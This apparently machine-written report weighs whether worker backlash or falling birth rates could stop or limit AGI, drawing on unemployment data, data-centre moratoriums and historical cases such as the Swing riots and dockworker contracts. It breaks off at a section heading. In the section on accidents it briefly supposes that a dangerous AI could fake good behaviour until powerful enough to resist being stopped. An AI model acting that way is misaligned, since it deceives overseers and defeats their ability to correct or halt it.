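# Whether public opposition or population decline would stop or limit advanced AI

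## What do the two claims say, and what would make them true?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most of the work people do for pay, at human level or better. Several large companies are trying to build it, and arguments over whether they will succeed mostly concern whether present methods will keep improving and whether there will be enough chips and electricity. There are also two non-technical arguments, one about politics and one about birth rates. People who make either argument think AGI may never spread widely, even if no obstacle in computer science prevents it.

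This report calls the political argument the opposition claim. In its strongest form, the claim is that workers will see that AI is taking their jobs, or is about to, and will use law, strikes and social pressure to restrict it before it has replaced them. Those who stand to lose are numerous and can vote, and the restrictions they win will hold. Economists call the loss of jobs or tasks to machines labour displacement. The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller made an early version of the argument in *A moral backlash against AI will probably slow down AGI* (2023), which treats the chance of a backlash as largely separate from whether AGI is possible. *Automation and its Discontents* (Sterri and Skjelbred, 2025) describes how mass job loss might lead labour movements in many countries to demand an enforceable international ban on research into the most advanced AI. Sterri and Skjelbred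 want that ban because they fear that advanced AI could wipe out humanity, so their paper is more a strategy than a forecast. It explains why job loss could lead to a ban but doesn't estimate how likely that is.

The population claim assumes that fewer people make fewer discoveries. If birth rates stay too low to keep the population steady, the number of researchers will eventually shrink, and so will the economy that pays for their work. On this view, progress will stall before anyone has built a machine that can do the missing people's work. Jones (2022), in *The End of Economic Growth?*, found that in standard growth models, if the population shrinks permanently, living standards stagnate as it falls towards zero. The economist Robin Hanson, in *How Much More Innovation Before Pause?*, expects innovation to nearly stop for centuries and thinks it will be hard to build human-level AI before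 then.

The total fertility rate is the number of children a woman would have over her life at current birth rates. It is a snapshot and doesn't describe any actual woman's life. The economist Jesús Fernández-Villaverde explains in an interview with Thompson, *The Global Fertility Crisis Is Worse Than You Probably Think*, why forecasters use it anyway. They would have to wait until women are about fifty to learn how many children they really had, which is decades too late for a forecast. The replacement rate is the fertility rate that keeps a population constant in the long run, about 2.1 in rich countries and nearer 2.2 worldwide. It is a little above two because slightly more boys than girls are born and some girls die before the end of their childbearing years. More than half of the world's 237 countries and territories are already below 2.1, according to *The Global Demographic Transition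 and Its Impact on Economic Power* (2026). The world as a whole is probably below replacement too, as Pethokoukis observes in his newsletter on technology and growth, and the fall in fertility coincides with the rise of capable machines.

How hard each claim is to prove depends on what counts as AGI. *What Will Remain for People to Do*, a paper on the future of paid work, defines it more strictly than the "most work" standard above, as machines that perform all economically useful tasks more productively than humans. AGI in this stricter sense is further off, so opponents have more time to organise and low birth rates have more time to take effect. Both definitions concern what machines can do, so AGI would still exist if a country forbade AI to practise medicine or law.

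### Where a block could fall, and how long it could last

Something could block AI at three points. Development is building a capable system, deployment is putting it to use, and diffusion is its spread from the first users through the rest of the economy. A block at any of these points might delay AI, partly limit it or stop it permanently. Someone who says that society will stop AI could therefore mean any of nine predictions.

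| | Delay | Partial limit | Permanent stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Development** | A legal pause on building larger models lapses after some years | Law caps the computing power that developers may use, and they work below the cap | A worldwide ban on building AGI holds indefinitely |
| **Deployment** | Regulators hold back a finished system until it passes tests | Law reserves some jobs, such as judging court cases, for people | AGI exists, but nobody anywhere may put it to work |
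| **Diffusion** | Firms adopt AI slowly because of union contracts or fear of lawsuits | AI takes over office work but stays rare in hospitals and schools | AGI is legal and on sale, yet never does more than a small share of all work |

The top right-hand cell describes the most demanding case. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, considers an indefinite, worldwide legal pause on large training runs, the long computations that produce new models. It cites the philosophers William MacAskill, who suggested waiting perhaps "a million years", and Nick Bostrom, who estimated that a delay of more than ten million years could be worth it if it cut the risk of human extinction or permanent ruin by one percentage point. These views about what would be worthwhile give no reason to expect that governments will impose such a pause.

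The economist Daniel Susskind describes a much milder limit in Transformer's *Would democracy survive an AGI-supercharged economy?*. People may prefer human artists, teachers and psychologists, and may feel a moral duty to keep a human involved in medicine or politics. Susskind accepts that these feelings could change as AI improves, so his limit belongs in the deployment row, somewhere between a partial limit and a delay.

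Evidence for one cell may not be evidence for another. For example, a town can refuse a data centre without stopping AGI. On 30 October 2026 the board of Delhi Township, near Lansing in Michigan, voted 6–0 to oppose a data centre of up to one gigawatt, which local economic developers and a Colorado company had pitched three days earlier. House (2026), in *Michigan township rejects data center pitch before talks even begin*, reports a packed meeting and a resolution that cited "overwhelming" opposition. Nobody can build the centre there unless the township rezones the land, so the opponents have probably won, but only at this site. The developers had not yet sought a company to build the centre, and they can still try another town. The vote did not interrupt the training of any model, and the township's residents can use AI as they did before.

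Many such votes could add up. Davis and Olson (2026), in *The $10 trillion AI buildout so far isn't stopping*, report 173 new data-centre moratoriums in the United States in June 2026, against 8 in June 2025. They also report that construction is still surging. The roughly twentyfold rise in moratoriums is good evidence that opposition to AI's physical infrastructure can organise quickly, but weak evidence that it will limit AI development, because builders can lose some sites and still have enough.

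The rows of the table are connected, though. Leicht argues in *Homeostatic AI Progress* that trouble in deployment slows development. The faster AI improves and spreads, the more economic and social friction it causes, which lengthens the cycle of releasing and improving systems and weakens the economic and political case for going further. Sterri and Skjelbred similarly argue that advanced models need enormous investments, and that investors will stop funding them if they see no prospect of profit. Yet they also think a ban on deployment alone would be unlikely to stop research, since patient investors could keep funding it while they looked for ways around the ban or tried to turn public opinion against it.

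These two considerations support opposite conclusions. Which one matters more depends on how long investors would wait for a market that the law has closed, and on how many other markets stay open. Banning AI from offices in one medium-sized country would barely weaken the business case for developing it, but a ban across most of the world's rich economies might destroy that case, so that limiting AI's use would also limit its development.

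The population claim belongs mainly in the development row, because it predicts a shortage of researchers and of the wealth that supports them. In Hanson's version, innovation resumes well after fertility has risen, plausibly many centuries from now. He is therefore forecasting a very long delay, which would become a permanent stop only if fertility never recovered.

### Two deadlines

Both claims are about timing. Opponents must win before firms, governments and ordinary users depend on AI so heavily that they will not give it up. But job losses are what motivate the opponents, and only AI that already works can cause many of them. Some workers may oppose AI before they lose their jobs, if they see what happens to workers in another country. But if the movement waits for widespread unemployment, the AI industry will already have many satisfied customers.

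Sterri and Skjelbred respond to a related objection, that AI may become dangerous long before enough workplaces use it to provoke a labour backlash. They argue that AI companies have to launch products along the way to persuade investors to keep funding them, so rapid automation may well come before the most dangerous systems do. This is a reasonable answer to the worry about danger, but it makes the worry about entrenchment worse, because every product that sells before the backlash adds people who would lose something from a ban.

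For the population claim to be true, population must fall far enough before AI can replace the missing workers and researchers. Hanson says that if cheap human-level AI arrives before the fall gets too deep, machines will replace the disappearing humans and growth will continue. Fernández-Villaverde tells Thompson that a population keeps growing for 15 to 30 years after fertility drops below replacement, and the United Nations forecast in *The Global Demographic Transition and Its Impact on Economic Power* has world population peaking in 2084. AI developers, by contrast, plan in years, and *Which matters more for the economy — babies or robots?* gives this difference in timescale as one reason why researchers on the two subjects so often fail to engage with each other.

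If opponents succeeded in delaying AI, they could also help make the population claim true. Hanson points out that policies to slow AI make his deadline harder to meet. If a moratorium held for sixty years and then collapsed, developers would resume work when the world's population was shrinking or about to shrink, and that decline might prolong the delay. The moratorium would have to last that long to matter, however. If population peaks in 2084, a five-year pause would make little difference.

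How much time opponents have left depends on where AI stands now. In December 2026, AI assistants are in everyday use, and AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks on a computer with little supervision, do real work in programming, research and offices. AI still can't do much physical work, and it can do tasks within many jobs but not the whole job, so it falls short of AGI as defined above. Adoption has tended to lag behind ability. Sterri and Skjelbred judged in 2025 that the best models could already partly substitute for large areas of knowledge work, but that businesses had been slow to adopt them. Investment is moving faster than adoption, as the $10 trillion in the title of Davis and Olson's article suggests. AI is not yet entrenched in most workplaces, but a great deal of capital already depends on it becoming so.

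### How the dispute usually runs

An exchange on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for discussing how to do the most good, is typical of arguments about population and AI. In *Demographic Collapse*, Malcolm and Simone Collins (2022) urged readers to treat falling birth rates as a neglected problem. They wrote that the size of an economy is the number of workers multiplied by what each produces. Output per worker grows linearly, they argued, but a population with low fertility shrinks by a constant proportion each generation, so the economy eventually shrinks too. Their example was South Korea, where, at 0.7 births per woman, 100 people will have 35 children, about 12 grandchildren and about 4 great-grandchildren.

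In the thread that followed, one reader raised what he called the obvious objection, that AI was progressing fast enough to make any demographic collapse irrelevant. The Collinses replied that "AI can fix it" is not an adequate answer, because one could say the same of almost any problem, including climate change. They thought it safer to bet that AI would reduce the workload somewhat. Their post had already called AI "by far the biggest wild card", because it can in effect add workers, while earlier technology could only raise each worker's output.

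Another reader asked whether productivity grows in a straight line. In rich countries, output per worker has usually grown by some percentage a year, compounding over time. A population that halves every sixty years shrinks by about 1.2 per cent a year, so productivity growth of 1.5 per cent would more than offset the loss, and total output would keep rising. The Collinses need a further premise for their conclusion to hold, which Jones and Hanson supply, that productivity grows more slowly when there are fewer people to have ideas.

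A contributor to another thread on the forum, *Is there a case for pronatalism as an effective cause area*, raises the same objection. The contributor cites predictions from Metaculus, a forecasting site, that the share of working-age Americans in the labour force will drop from 63 per cent to 58 per cent in 2035 and 46 per cent in the 2040s. The contributor then asks why a shortage of workers would do any harm if AI is going to reduce the demand for them that much.

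People in both threads disagree about whether AI would rescue a shrinking economy. The population claim raises an earlier question, which is whether a shrinking economy could still produce the AI. The reader who had asked about productivity also thought the whole matter irrelevant, because they expected AI capable of automating many jobs in less than twenty years. If that is right, neither question matters, because the AI would arrive while the world's population was still growing. If it takes a century instead, the Collinses were right to reject the objection.

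## Why might people stop AI before it replaces human work?

For public opposition to stop AI before it replaces human work, people who lose their jobs to AI, or fear they will, would have to blame AI, come to see building or using it as wrong, organise, win a law, and get governments to enforce it. No step is enough on its own to bring about the next.

| Step | What it needs | Where it can break |
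|---|---|---|
| **Job loss, or fear of it** | Losses that people notice, or a forecast that they believe | Firms stop hiring and dismiss nobody, so few people can point to a job they lost |
| **Blame** | A widely believed story that AI is the cause | People blame interest rates, foreign competition or themselves |
| **Moral stigma** | A feeling that making or using AI is shameful | People who dislike the industry go on using its products |
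| **Organisation** | Unions, parties or campaigns with money and a shared demand | The losers work in different trades and countries and want different things |
| **Law** | A majority that wants limits on the technology itself | Voters settle for money |
| **Enforcement** | Inspectors, penalties and public support that lasts for years | Firms find ways around the law or move abroad |

If each of the six steps had an 80 per cent chance of succeeding, independently of the others, all six would succeed only about a quarter of the time. That estimate is probably too low, because public anger would make several steps more likely to succeed at once, and opponents may be able to skip some. Miller thinks stigma could slow AI without much help from the law, and Leicht thinks politicians may pass restrictions before many people have lost their jobs.

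### Stigma as a substitute for law

Miller wrote his essay in May 2023 for a contest about how likely AGI was by 2043. He argued that most forecasters ask how hard the technical problem is and assume that talent and money will keep flowing into AI. He thinks moral disgust could cut off both.

Unemployment is the first trigger Miller lists for a backlash against AI. He expected AI to put lawyers, accountants, journalists and programmers out of work before manual workers. These people are educated and politically active, and without jobs they would have time to organise. Some would have savings to live on, and many would have children whose prospects looked no better than their own. Miller expected the backlash between 2028 and 2043, 5 to 20 years after he wrote.

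His other triggers don't require anyone to lose a job. Some involve sex, including AI-made pornography of real people and sex robots that look like children. Others involve violence, such as hacked cars that cause pile-ups or drones that hunt down a politician. He also lists propaganda, new addictive drugs, and AI that pushes people into gambling and debt. Each new kind of harm would bring more press coverage, and two centuries of stories since *Frankenstein* have prepared the public to think badly of artificial minds.

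Miller then describes how stigma could slow AI research before any parliament acts. Recruitment would suffer first. If friends and family thought AI research was evil, researchers could leave for computer games or cybersecurity, where the pay is also good. Miller thinks most would, because they are used to prestige and have no experience of being hated. Investors would leave too, since many funds already screen companies on ethical grounds. A small AI laboratory could damage the reputation of the large corporation that owns it until the corporation sold or closed it. Chip suppliers, banks, law firms and even landlords might refuse to deal with the industry. In Miller's account, laws would come late and mostly formalise what people already believe. The stigma would make those laws easier to enforce, because colleagues and neighbours would report anyone who broke them.

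Stigma could slow AI without a ban, but it would have to be very intense. Miller compares it to the stigma against convicted sex offenders. Alcohol, tobacco, pornography and gambling are among Miller's examples of industries that ethical investors avoid, yet all of them still make plenty of money because customers want what they sell. AI also has a great many customers, and there is little sign that investors are withdrawing their money. Roytburg (2026), in *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low*, reports that net American imports of the large computers used for AI were running at $450 billion a year in the summer of 2026, up from roughly $50 billion a year through 2023.

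### Accidents or unemployment as the spur

The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne argue in *AI Survival Stories* that small AI accidents might also frighten people into banning dangerous research. They argue that work to prevent these accidents could therefore backfire, because people may stay complacent until a catastrophe. They suggest it might be better to let some accidents happen and use them to win a ban.

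Sterri and Skjelbred agree that people will not support a ban until they can see harm, but they reject using accidents to win that support. Campaigners would be making serious harm more likely for a ban that might never come or might prove unnecessary. Accidents are also an unreliable way to get a ban. If a system kills a few people, its makers can blame a technical fault and promise to fix it. If it nearly kills everyone, it may be too late to act. There may also be no warning at all, because a dangerous system could fake good behavior until it was powerful enough to stop.

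Sterri and Skjelbred propose unrest over automation instead. A company can't easily describe a million lost jobs as a glitch. Unions and small businesses that aren't interested in AI safety would care about the job losses, and unions already have some experience working across borders. Sterri and Skjelbred also think allowing job losses is more defensible than allowing accidents, because societies already let firms replace workers with machines with proper notice.

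The strategy depends on speed. On this account, workers unite when automation hits many of them quickly and from outside. If it comes gradually, new kinds of work appear, governments calm people with small concessions, and displaced workers may each conclude that they failed to keep up. Sterri and Skjelbred therefore suggest that campaigners might, in the short run, support faster automation and oppose job protections, taxes on AI and a basic income, because these policies reduce the harm to workers.

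They admit that this plan is ethically dubious and could go badly. Mass unemployment among skilled people might give terrorists better recruits, or bring to power authoritarians who would never sign an international ban. Campaigners who had helped to speed up automation would also have little credibility leading a revolt against it. Some would have to push automation while others organised the workers, and the plan could collapse if the public learned of it, which is a real difficulty now that it has been published. This matters less if one reads the paper as an account of how a ban might come about, because companies will automate for profit whether or not campaigners encourage them.

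### When labour politics might turn

In *AI Policy & Labor Politics*, an essay from early 2025, Leicht expects jobs to crowd out other questions in AI policy, including safety and competition with China. Voters notice when their friends lose work, and every large party has experience promising to protect jobs. The parties also have policies ready, including job guarantees, oversight rules that slow adoption, and bans on automating particular tasks. A government could also simply stop helping the industry get quick permits and new power supplies. Leicht thinks these steps are so easy that politicians may take them before job losses appear at scale.

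He also expects job losses to divide the coalition around President Trump. Its populists won votes by promising jobs, while its technology executives consider any slowdown in AI unacceptable. The two sides already fought in December 2024 over visas for skilled foreign workers. The executives mostly won that dispute, so a split in the coalition would not necessarily lead to restrictions on AI.

*The Politics of Jobless Prosperity*, a May 2026 essay in the newsletter Free Systems, predicts that a backlash against AI will come later. It distinguishes a backlash, which involves concrete demands for punitive policies, from anxiety about AI, and argues that Americans have so far reached only anxiety. It expects a backlash to start when unemployment has risen by at least two percentage points and people have a clear story that AI is to blame.

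The author calls the figure arbitrary but gives a reason for it. In recent estimates, each extra point of unemployment lowers the vote share of the sitting president's party by about one point. A two-point shift in the vote would have been enough to change the winner in 2024. But the estimates come mostly from periods when jobs and output fell together, and AI might destroy jobs while the economy boomed. The author expects voters would then be furious at being shut out of the boom, but there is no modern American case on that scale to test this against.

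The two essays disagree about whether politicians wait for the damage before acting. The data-centre moratoriums of 2026 fit Leicht's timing better, since they multiplied without a surge in unemployment. But they are poor evidence about labour politics, because people have many reasons besides jobs to oppose a data centre near their homes.

### What AI had done to jobs by late 2026

AI has not yet caused a large rise in American unemployment. *What is really happening to jobs?*, a review from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, compares occupations by their exposure to AI. Since 2022, unemployment has risen by 0.77 percentage points in the most exposed fifth and by 0.85 points in the least exposed fifth. Both rises are less than half of the two-point trigger. If AI were the main cause, we would expect a larger rise in the most exposed fifth.

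The clearest sign of trouble is in the employment of young workers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from the payroll company ADP that cover 3.5 to 5 million employees a month, up to June 2026. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, employment of people aged 22 to 25 has fallen by about 11 per cent in the occupations more exposed to AI and grown by about 10 per cent in the rest. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations is therefore about 19 per cent lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others. In data from a year earlier, the gap was 15 per cent. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

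The gap comes mainly from employers hiring fewer young people, and the declines are in occupations where AI mostly does the task itself rather than helping a person do it. One would expect this pattern if AI were responsible, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues avoid claiming that it is. The two groups of occupations had diverged at times before ChatGPT, and the gap is smaller in national surveys and when the researchers control for education. SIEPR also cites two papers in which hiring in exposed occupations began to fall after American interest rates rose in March 2022, months before ChatGPT came out. Interest rates are unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the gap kept widening long after they peaked.

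In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) looked for the same trouble in unemployment figures and did not find it. In June, July and August 2026, when new graduates look for work, unemployment among Americans aged 22 to 25 with a bachelor's degree did not jump compared with earlier summers. Nor did it rise significantly compared with unemployment among older graduates or young people without degrees. Including graduates who wanted a job but weren't actively searching raised the rate by nearly two percentage points, but there was still no significant increase in 2026.

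Both studies could be right. A graduate who can't find work as a programmer and takes a restaurant job widens the gap in the payroll data but isn't unemployed. If many young people are doing this, AI may already be changing careers without raising unemployment.

A report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US describes something similar among office workers of all ages. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) says its researchers found 1.5 million fewer American white-collar jobs than expected from the growth of 2005 to 2019. They wrote that the missing workers were never hired, and they warn that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may account for part of the shortfall. The number also depends on assuming that the old trend would have continued.

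The case for AI as a cause is stronger in call centres. Worldwide employment there is 5.3 per cent below its December 2023 peak, according to Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026. It has fallen year on year for eight quarters in a row, after no year-on-year falls in the earlier readings, which go back to 2009. The decline began in rich countries as AI chatbots spread. In middle-income countries, call-centre jobs grew in step with other office jobs until the release of ChatGPT, then stalled or shrank while the others kept growing, so a general slump is an unlikely explanation.

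Call-centre employment in the Philippines nearly doubled between 2016 and 2025, to 2 million, according to Outsource Accelerator's *AI boom is growing offshore call centers, not shrinking them*. The economist Emma Harrington told Fortune that AI may make it easier to trade labour between countries by lowering language barriers. Some jobs that rich countries lost may therefore have moved abroad, although relocation alone can't explain a fall in the worldwide total. Most workers who leave these jobs in middle-income countries don't move to better ones. Half of those who change jobs go into other customer service, sales or office work, usually for less pay. These workers have a grievance but can't vote in the United States, where many of the leading AI companies are.

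Campaigners may find workers' share of American income a more useful statistic. It fell to 52.8 per cent in the second quarter of 2026, which Roytburg reports is the lowest since the government began measuring it in 1947. On a different official measure, pay and benefits made up 49.6 per cent of gross domestic income in the third quarter, according to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026).

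AI probably explains little of this decline. EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026) quotes Federal Reserve official Barr, who says the decline began in 2001. *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026) shows that the share has mostly stayed between 54 and 57 per cent since 2010, so it was already low when ChatGPT appeared. The economist Gregory Daco told Roytburg that the productivity gains behind the latest fall came from older automation, restrained hiring and capital spending. The share can also fall without anyone losing a job, if profits grow faster than pay.

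### Blame, money and speed

So far, the job losses have been gradual and scattered, the pattern that Sterri and Skjelbred think prevents a revolt. *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* offers a partial reply. It cites research by Ansolabehere, Meredith and Snowberg, who found that voters judge the economy by what happens to people like themselves. A secure employee whose daughter can't find a first job may vote as though he were out of work himself. Voters like him would make the aggrieved group much larger than the group of displaced workers, but they may not know what to blame.

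Few workers can say from their own experience that AI has harmed them. SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026) describes a YouGov survey of 1,250 American workers that the sociologist Jeffrey Dixon commissioned in summer 2026. About 3 per cent said they had lost a job because of AI since 2023, and about 9 per cent said they had won a promotion or advancement related to it. The question did not cover people who missed out on a job because of AI, and they seem to be the main losers so far. Rejected applicants rarely learn whether AI was the reason.

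Employers may lead the public to blame AI for unemployment while its real effect is still small. SIEPR notes that companies increasingly cite AI when they announce layoffs, but doubts many of these claims. Some companies seem to be cutting jobs to free cash for investment in AI, or to reverse excess hiring from the pandemic. Even if the explanation is false, it can have as much political effect as a true one.

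Workers who do blame AI might still prefer compensation to a ban, and AI companies have begun to propose it. OpenAI has suggested a 32-hour week at full pay and a public wealth fund. Anthropic has raised the idea of help for displaced workers, modelled on American aid for people who lose their jobs to foreign trade. Irwin and Brown report that Gene Sperling, who advised three presidents on economic policy, prefers jobs to cash and would use revenue from AI's productivity gains to create work in caregiving, education and public services. Any of these policies might satisfy voters while AI continued to spread.

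*The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* doubts that the public would accept a settlement written by AI companies. Roosevelt's advisers designed the New Deal under pressure from strikes and populist movements, and the paper expects displaced workers to demand more than the companies have offered. They would likely demand moratoriums on AI in particular industries, a requirement that workers consent to automation, much heavier taxes, and intervention in how the largest AI companies are structured. This is a good reason to expect conflict but a weaker reason to expect an end to AI, because the demands would restrict its use and make its owners pay without banning the development of AGI.

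A reader who replied to Miller's essay gave a better argument for refusing the money. While employers need workers, workers can enforce a bargain by striking. Once AI does all the work, a company or government could stop the payments and nobody could force it to resume them. The argument is sound, but people would have to turn down an income now to keep their bargaining power later, and someone who has just lost a job may not be able to afford that.

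The same reader feared that replacement would come too fast for politics. Most people might not realise that AGI was about to take their jobs until shortly before it could, and once it could, they would have no leverage. Sterri and Skjelbred partly answer this fear by pointing out that AI companies must sell products along the way. Slow adoption also makes it less likely that people would be caught unprepared. SIEPR cites a Census Bureau survey in which about 20 per cent of American firms use AI, and another survey in which 80 per cent of executives said that AI had yet to change their headcount or improve productivity. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has warned that unemployment could reach 10 to 20 per cent within five years. Even over those five years, Americans would vote in at least two national elections. The reader's fear is realistic only if AI improves suddenly and firms adopt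 it much faster than they have so far.

At present, opponents of AI have more reason to worry that replacement will be too slow to alarm anyone. In early 2025, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz objected to Leicht that programmers were not resisting the automation of their own work. Leicht replied that the tools were not yet good enough to displace them. The tools are far better now, but SIEPR reports that job ads for software developers have grown faster over the past year than ads for other occupations, so most programmers still have little reason to resist.

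Economists surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute expected unemployment of around 5 per cent, and only 6 per cent in 2030 even if AI advanced rapidly. If they are right, the two-point unemployment trigger may never be reached. A crisis could also occur without setting it off, because people without jobs count as unemployed only if they are looking for work. In the rapid scenario, the economists expected more people to leave the labour force, but they disagreed widely about how many.

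Opponents would then have to rely on fear of what AI may do next, or on Miller's other triggers. An ordinary recession might help them more than AI itself would. Unemployment can rise by two percentage points for reasons unrelated to AI, and if employers were still blaming AI for layoffs, many voters would believe them.

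## Have societies stopped profitable technologies before?

Technological restraint is a society's decision not to build or use a technology that it could profit from. Workers have often demanded restraint to keep their jobs and have sometimes won it, usually in a single town, port or state. Restraints that spread across many countries mostly arose from other motives, such as fear of accidents or a feeling that the technology was wrong.

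### Guilds, rulers and Luddites

In early modern Europe, the authorities often took the workers' side. Guilds, which controlled entry to crafts, fought inventions that could put their members out of work. The economic historian Carl Benedikt Frey argues that rulers usually banned the machines because they feared unrest, according to a review of his work by FEPS, a European think tank. Some bans lasted for generations. The ribbon loom, which let one person weave many ribbons at once, was illegal in Cologne from 1676 and throughout Germany from 1685, and Saxony did not openly permit it until 1765.

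Frey's book *The Technology Trap* distinguishes technologies that help people work, such as a laptop, from those that replace them, such as a factory robot. Frey argues that the spread of a replacing technology depends on who gains from it and who holds political power. Before the Industrial Revolution, a ruler who allowed a new loom gained little and risked a riot. Trade and military rivalry made bans riskier, because a state that kept a machine out could lose markets, and eventually wars, to a state that used it. The British government came to see mechanised factories as critical to its position in trade and backed the mill owners.

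The Luddites were textile workers who rioted across the English Midlands between 1811 and 1816. According to Stanford Social Innovation Review's *The Technology Trap*, they were organised, not the ragtag mob of legend. But few of them could vote, and the government sent troops against them. In 1812 Parliament made machine-breaking a capital crime. Their uprising was one of many riots against machinery in Europe and China. According to Origins' *The Fourth Industrial Revolution and the Ghosts of Ned Ludd*, even historians now call all machine-breakers Luddites, which obscures what this particular group wanted.

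Other economic historians give politics a smaller role than Frey does. S. R. Epstein argued that guilds trained apprentices and helped techniques spread between towns, so they may have done technology more good than harm. Robert Allen explains Britain's early lead by its high wages and cheap coal, which made machines worth buying there sooner than elsewhere. If Allen is right, many continental employers would not have bought the new machines even without a ban. Frey's example of Spain, where average incomes hardly rose between the first and eighteenth centuries, doesn't settle how much politics mattered, because FEPS acknowledges that the stagnation had many causes.

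According to a *Book review* on an online forum, workers probably could not block technology on this scale again, because guilds and unions are much weaker and governments now make international competitiveness a top priority. This objection is strong for AI, since governments already treat it as a matter of national rivalry. But unlike most of the Luddites, who resorted to breaking machines, the people who stand to lose from AI can vote.

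### The threshing-machine riots

Machines often spread in hard times, so a riot that follows a machine's arrival may have another cause. The best evidence that machines can cause unrest comes from the Captain Swing riots of 1830 to 1832, when English farm workers burned property and smashed threshing machines. Hand threshing, which loosens grain from its husk, had provided up to half of a rural labourer's winter income. A horse-powered machine let each worker thresh about five times as much, and a water-powered one about ten times.

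Caprettini and Voth (2020), in *Rage against the Machines*, compared 9,674 parishes in England and Wales. To find the machines, they searched 60 regional newspapers from 1800 to 1830 for advertisements that mentioned one, usually because a farm was for sale, and added those listed in farming surveys of the period. They identified riots from judicial records and newspapers. The chance of a riot was 13.6 per cent in parishes without a recorded machine and 26.1 per cent in parishes with one.

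The difference could be misleading, because farmers who expected trouble may have avoided buying machines. Caprettini and Voth therefore looked for something that affected the number of machines but gave nobody a reason to riot, and chose soil type. Early threshing machines were profitable only for wheat, and English farmers grew less wheat on heavy clay. Parishes with only heavy soil had about half as many machines as parishes with no heavy soil. The two kinds of parish had been about equally peaceful before 1830, so if the light-soil parishes then rioted more, the machines were probably the reason. By this method, each extra machine led to 6.4 to 6.6 more riots, compared with about 0.4 in the simple comparison.

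The larger figure is probably too high. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, but newspaper advertisements had mentioned machines in only 36 of them. If the records missed most machines, riots caused by several machines would be attributed to one. The conclusion that machines led to unrest doesn't depend on the exact figure.

Workers were less likely to riot where they could find other work. In the half of parishes closer to a manufacturing town, the link between machines and riots was only a third as strong. Caprettini and Voth call this result suggestive, because the soil method doesn't work well on half the data. If it holds, it matters for AGI, which by definition could do most of the jobs displaced workers might move to. With the gradual job losses of recent years, by contrast, most people can still find other work.

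The rioters attacked 514 machines in the second half of 1830 alone. The army put the riots down, and a special commission passed 252 death sentences. It is less clear whether the riots slowed the adoption of machines. The abstract of a 2017 draft of *Rage Against the Machines* reported that areas that had rioted fell behind in technology adoption and patents for decades. The published paper leaves this finding out, so the finding is weak evidence for even a local delay. Voth's lesson, as he told the American Economic Association, is that societies should let technology make them more productive while making sure that "people don't lose out too much".

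### Where workers have kept machines out

Dockworkers on the American East and Gulf coasts have resisted new machinery far more successfully than the Luddites did. Their union, the International Longshoremen's Association, bargains with USMX, an alliance of port employers. Under USMX's *Master Contract*, no port from Maine to Texas may build a fully automated terminal, use fully automated equipment to handle containers, or operate ship-to-shore cranes remotely before 30 September 2030. An employer that wants other new technology must first negotiate staffing with the local union, normally within 120 days. If they can't agree, the dispute goes to a joint committee and then to an arbitrator, whose decision is final. A terminal that breaks these rules owes $10,000 a day, and if it refuses to admit the violation, the union may withhold labour.

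The contract still allows a lot of automation. It defines "fully automated" as "devoid of human interaction", so a crane with one person at the controls is acceptable. Employers may remotely operate the cranes that stack containers in the yard, as long as each crane has its own operator while the terminal is serving ships and trucks at once. The union has no general veto over new equipment, because an arbitrator can settle disputes about it. FreightWaves' *ILA members overwhelmingly approve new contract covering East, Gulf coast ports* describes the deal as limited automation in return for job guarantees. The contract also raised pay by 62 per cent over six years. The International Longshoremen's Association (2025) announced that nearly 99 per cent of its voting members had approved it.

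The same contract preserves an older bargain over shipping containers. Containers let dockworkers load a ship without packing its cargo piece by piece, which eliminated much of their work. Since 1960, employers have paid a royalty of a dollar per ton on cargo in containers that union members did not pack or unpack, and the money supplements dockworkers' wages. The union won its members a share of the gains from containers but did not stop ports from using them.

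West Coast dockworkers accepted terms that their eastern colleagues refused. In a letter about a Los Angeles terminal, the Pacific Maritime Association (2019), which represents West Coast employers, quotes a contract that allows fully mechanised and robotic terminals and states that they will displace workers. The two coasts have the same national government and similar cranes, so local bargaining seems to explain the difference better than any national attitude to automation.

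New Jersey has protected petrol-station attendants for even longer, by banning self-service since 1949, although the attendants did not win the law on their own. According to the Knee Regulatory Research Center's *The Odd Staying Power of NJ Filling Station Attendants* (2026), a small station had begun selling cheaper fuel to drivers who pumped it themselves, and its larger competitors petitioned the state to stop this. They cited jobs and safety, and the safety argument may have had some merit given the pumps of the 1940s. Today the law protects about 7,000 jobs that pay around $16 an hour. Fines, aimed mainly at the stations, are $50 to $250 for a first offence and $500 for each later one.

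In a poll reported by Wildstein (2026) in *N.J. voters still don't want to pump their own gas*, 64 per cent of voters wanted to keep New Jersey's ban on self-service gas and 24 per cent wanted to allow self-service. *NJ Voters Still Prefer Full Service at the Pumps* (FDU Poll, 2026) adds that opinion has hardly moved in more than a decade. A bill to repeal the ban, the *Motorist Fueling Choice and Convenience Act* (New Jersey Senate, 2026), therefore goes against public opinion. But such bans can end. Oregon adopted one in 1951 and relaxed it in rural areas in 2017, and its senators voted to scrap it after 72 years (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2023).

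In both cases the work has to happen close to the customer. A ship bound for New York has to unload near there, and few people would drive to another state for every tank of petrol. Dockworkers can also hold up almost everything that arrives by container if they strike. Petrol attendants have no such power, but their protection costs other people very little. Knee estimates that repeal would lower the price by about 4.4 cents a gallon, or $22 a year for a driver who buys 500 gallons, and prices in Oregon showed no clear change after repeal.

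Some jobs that AI could take are also local. A state could require human judges, nurses or schoolteachers for decades, and most of its residents might approve. Programmers and call-centre workers have much weaker protection, because a customer can buy the same service from a firm in another state or country. These precedents make partial limits on AI use quite plausible, particularly where the state already licenses the work, but they give little reason to expect that workers could stop anyone from building AGI.

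### When the motive was fear or disgust

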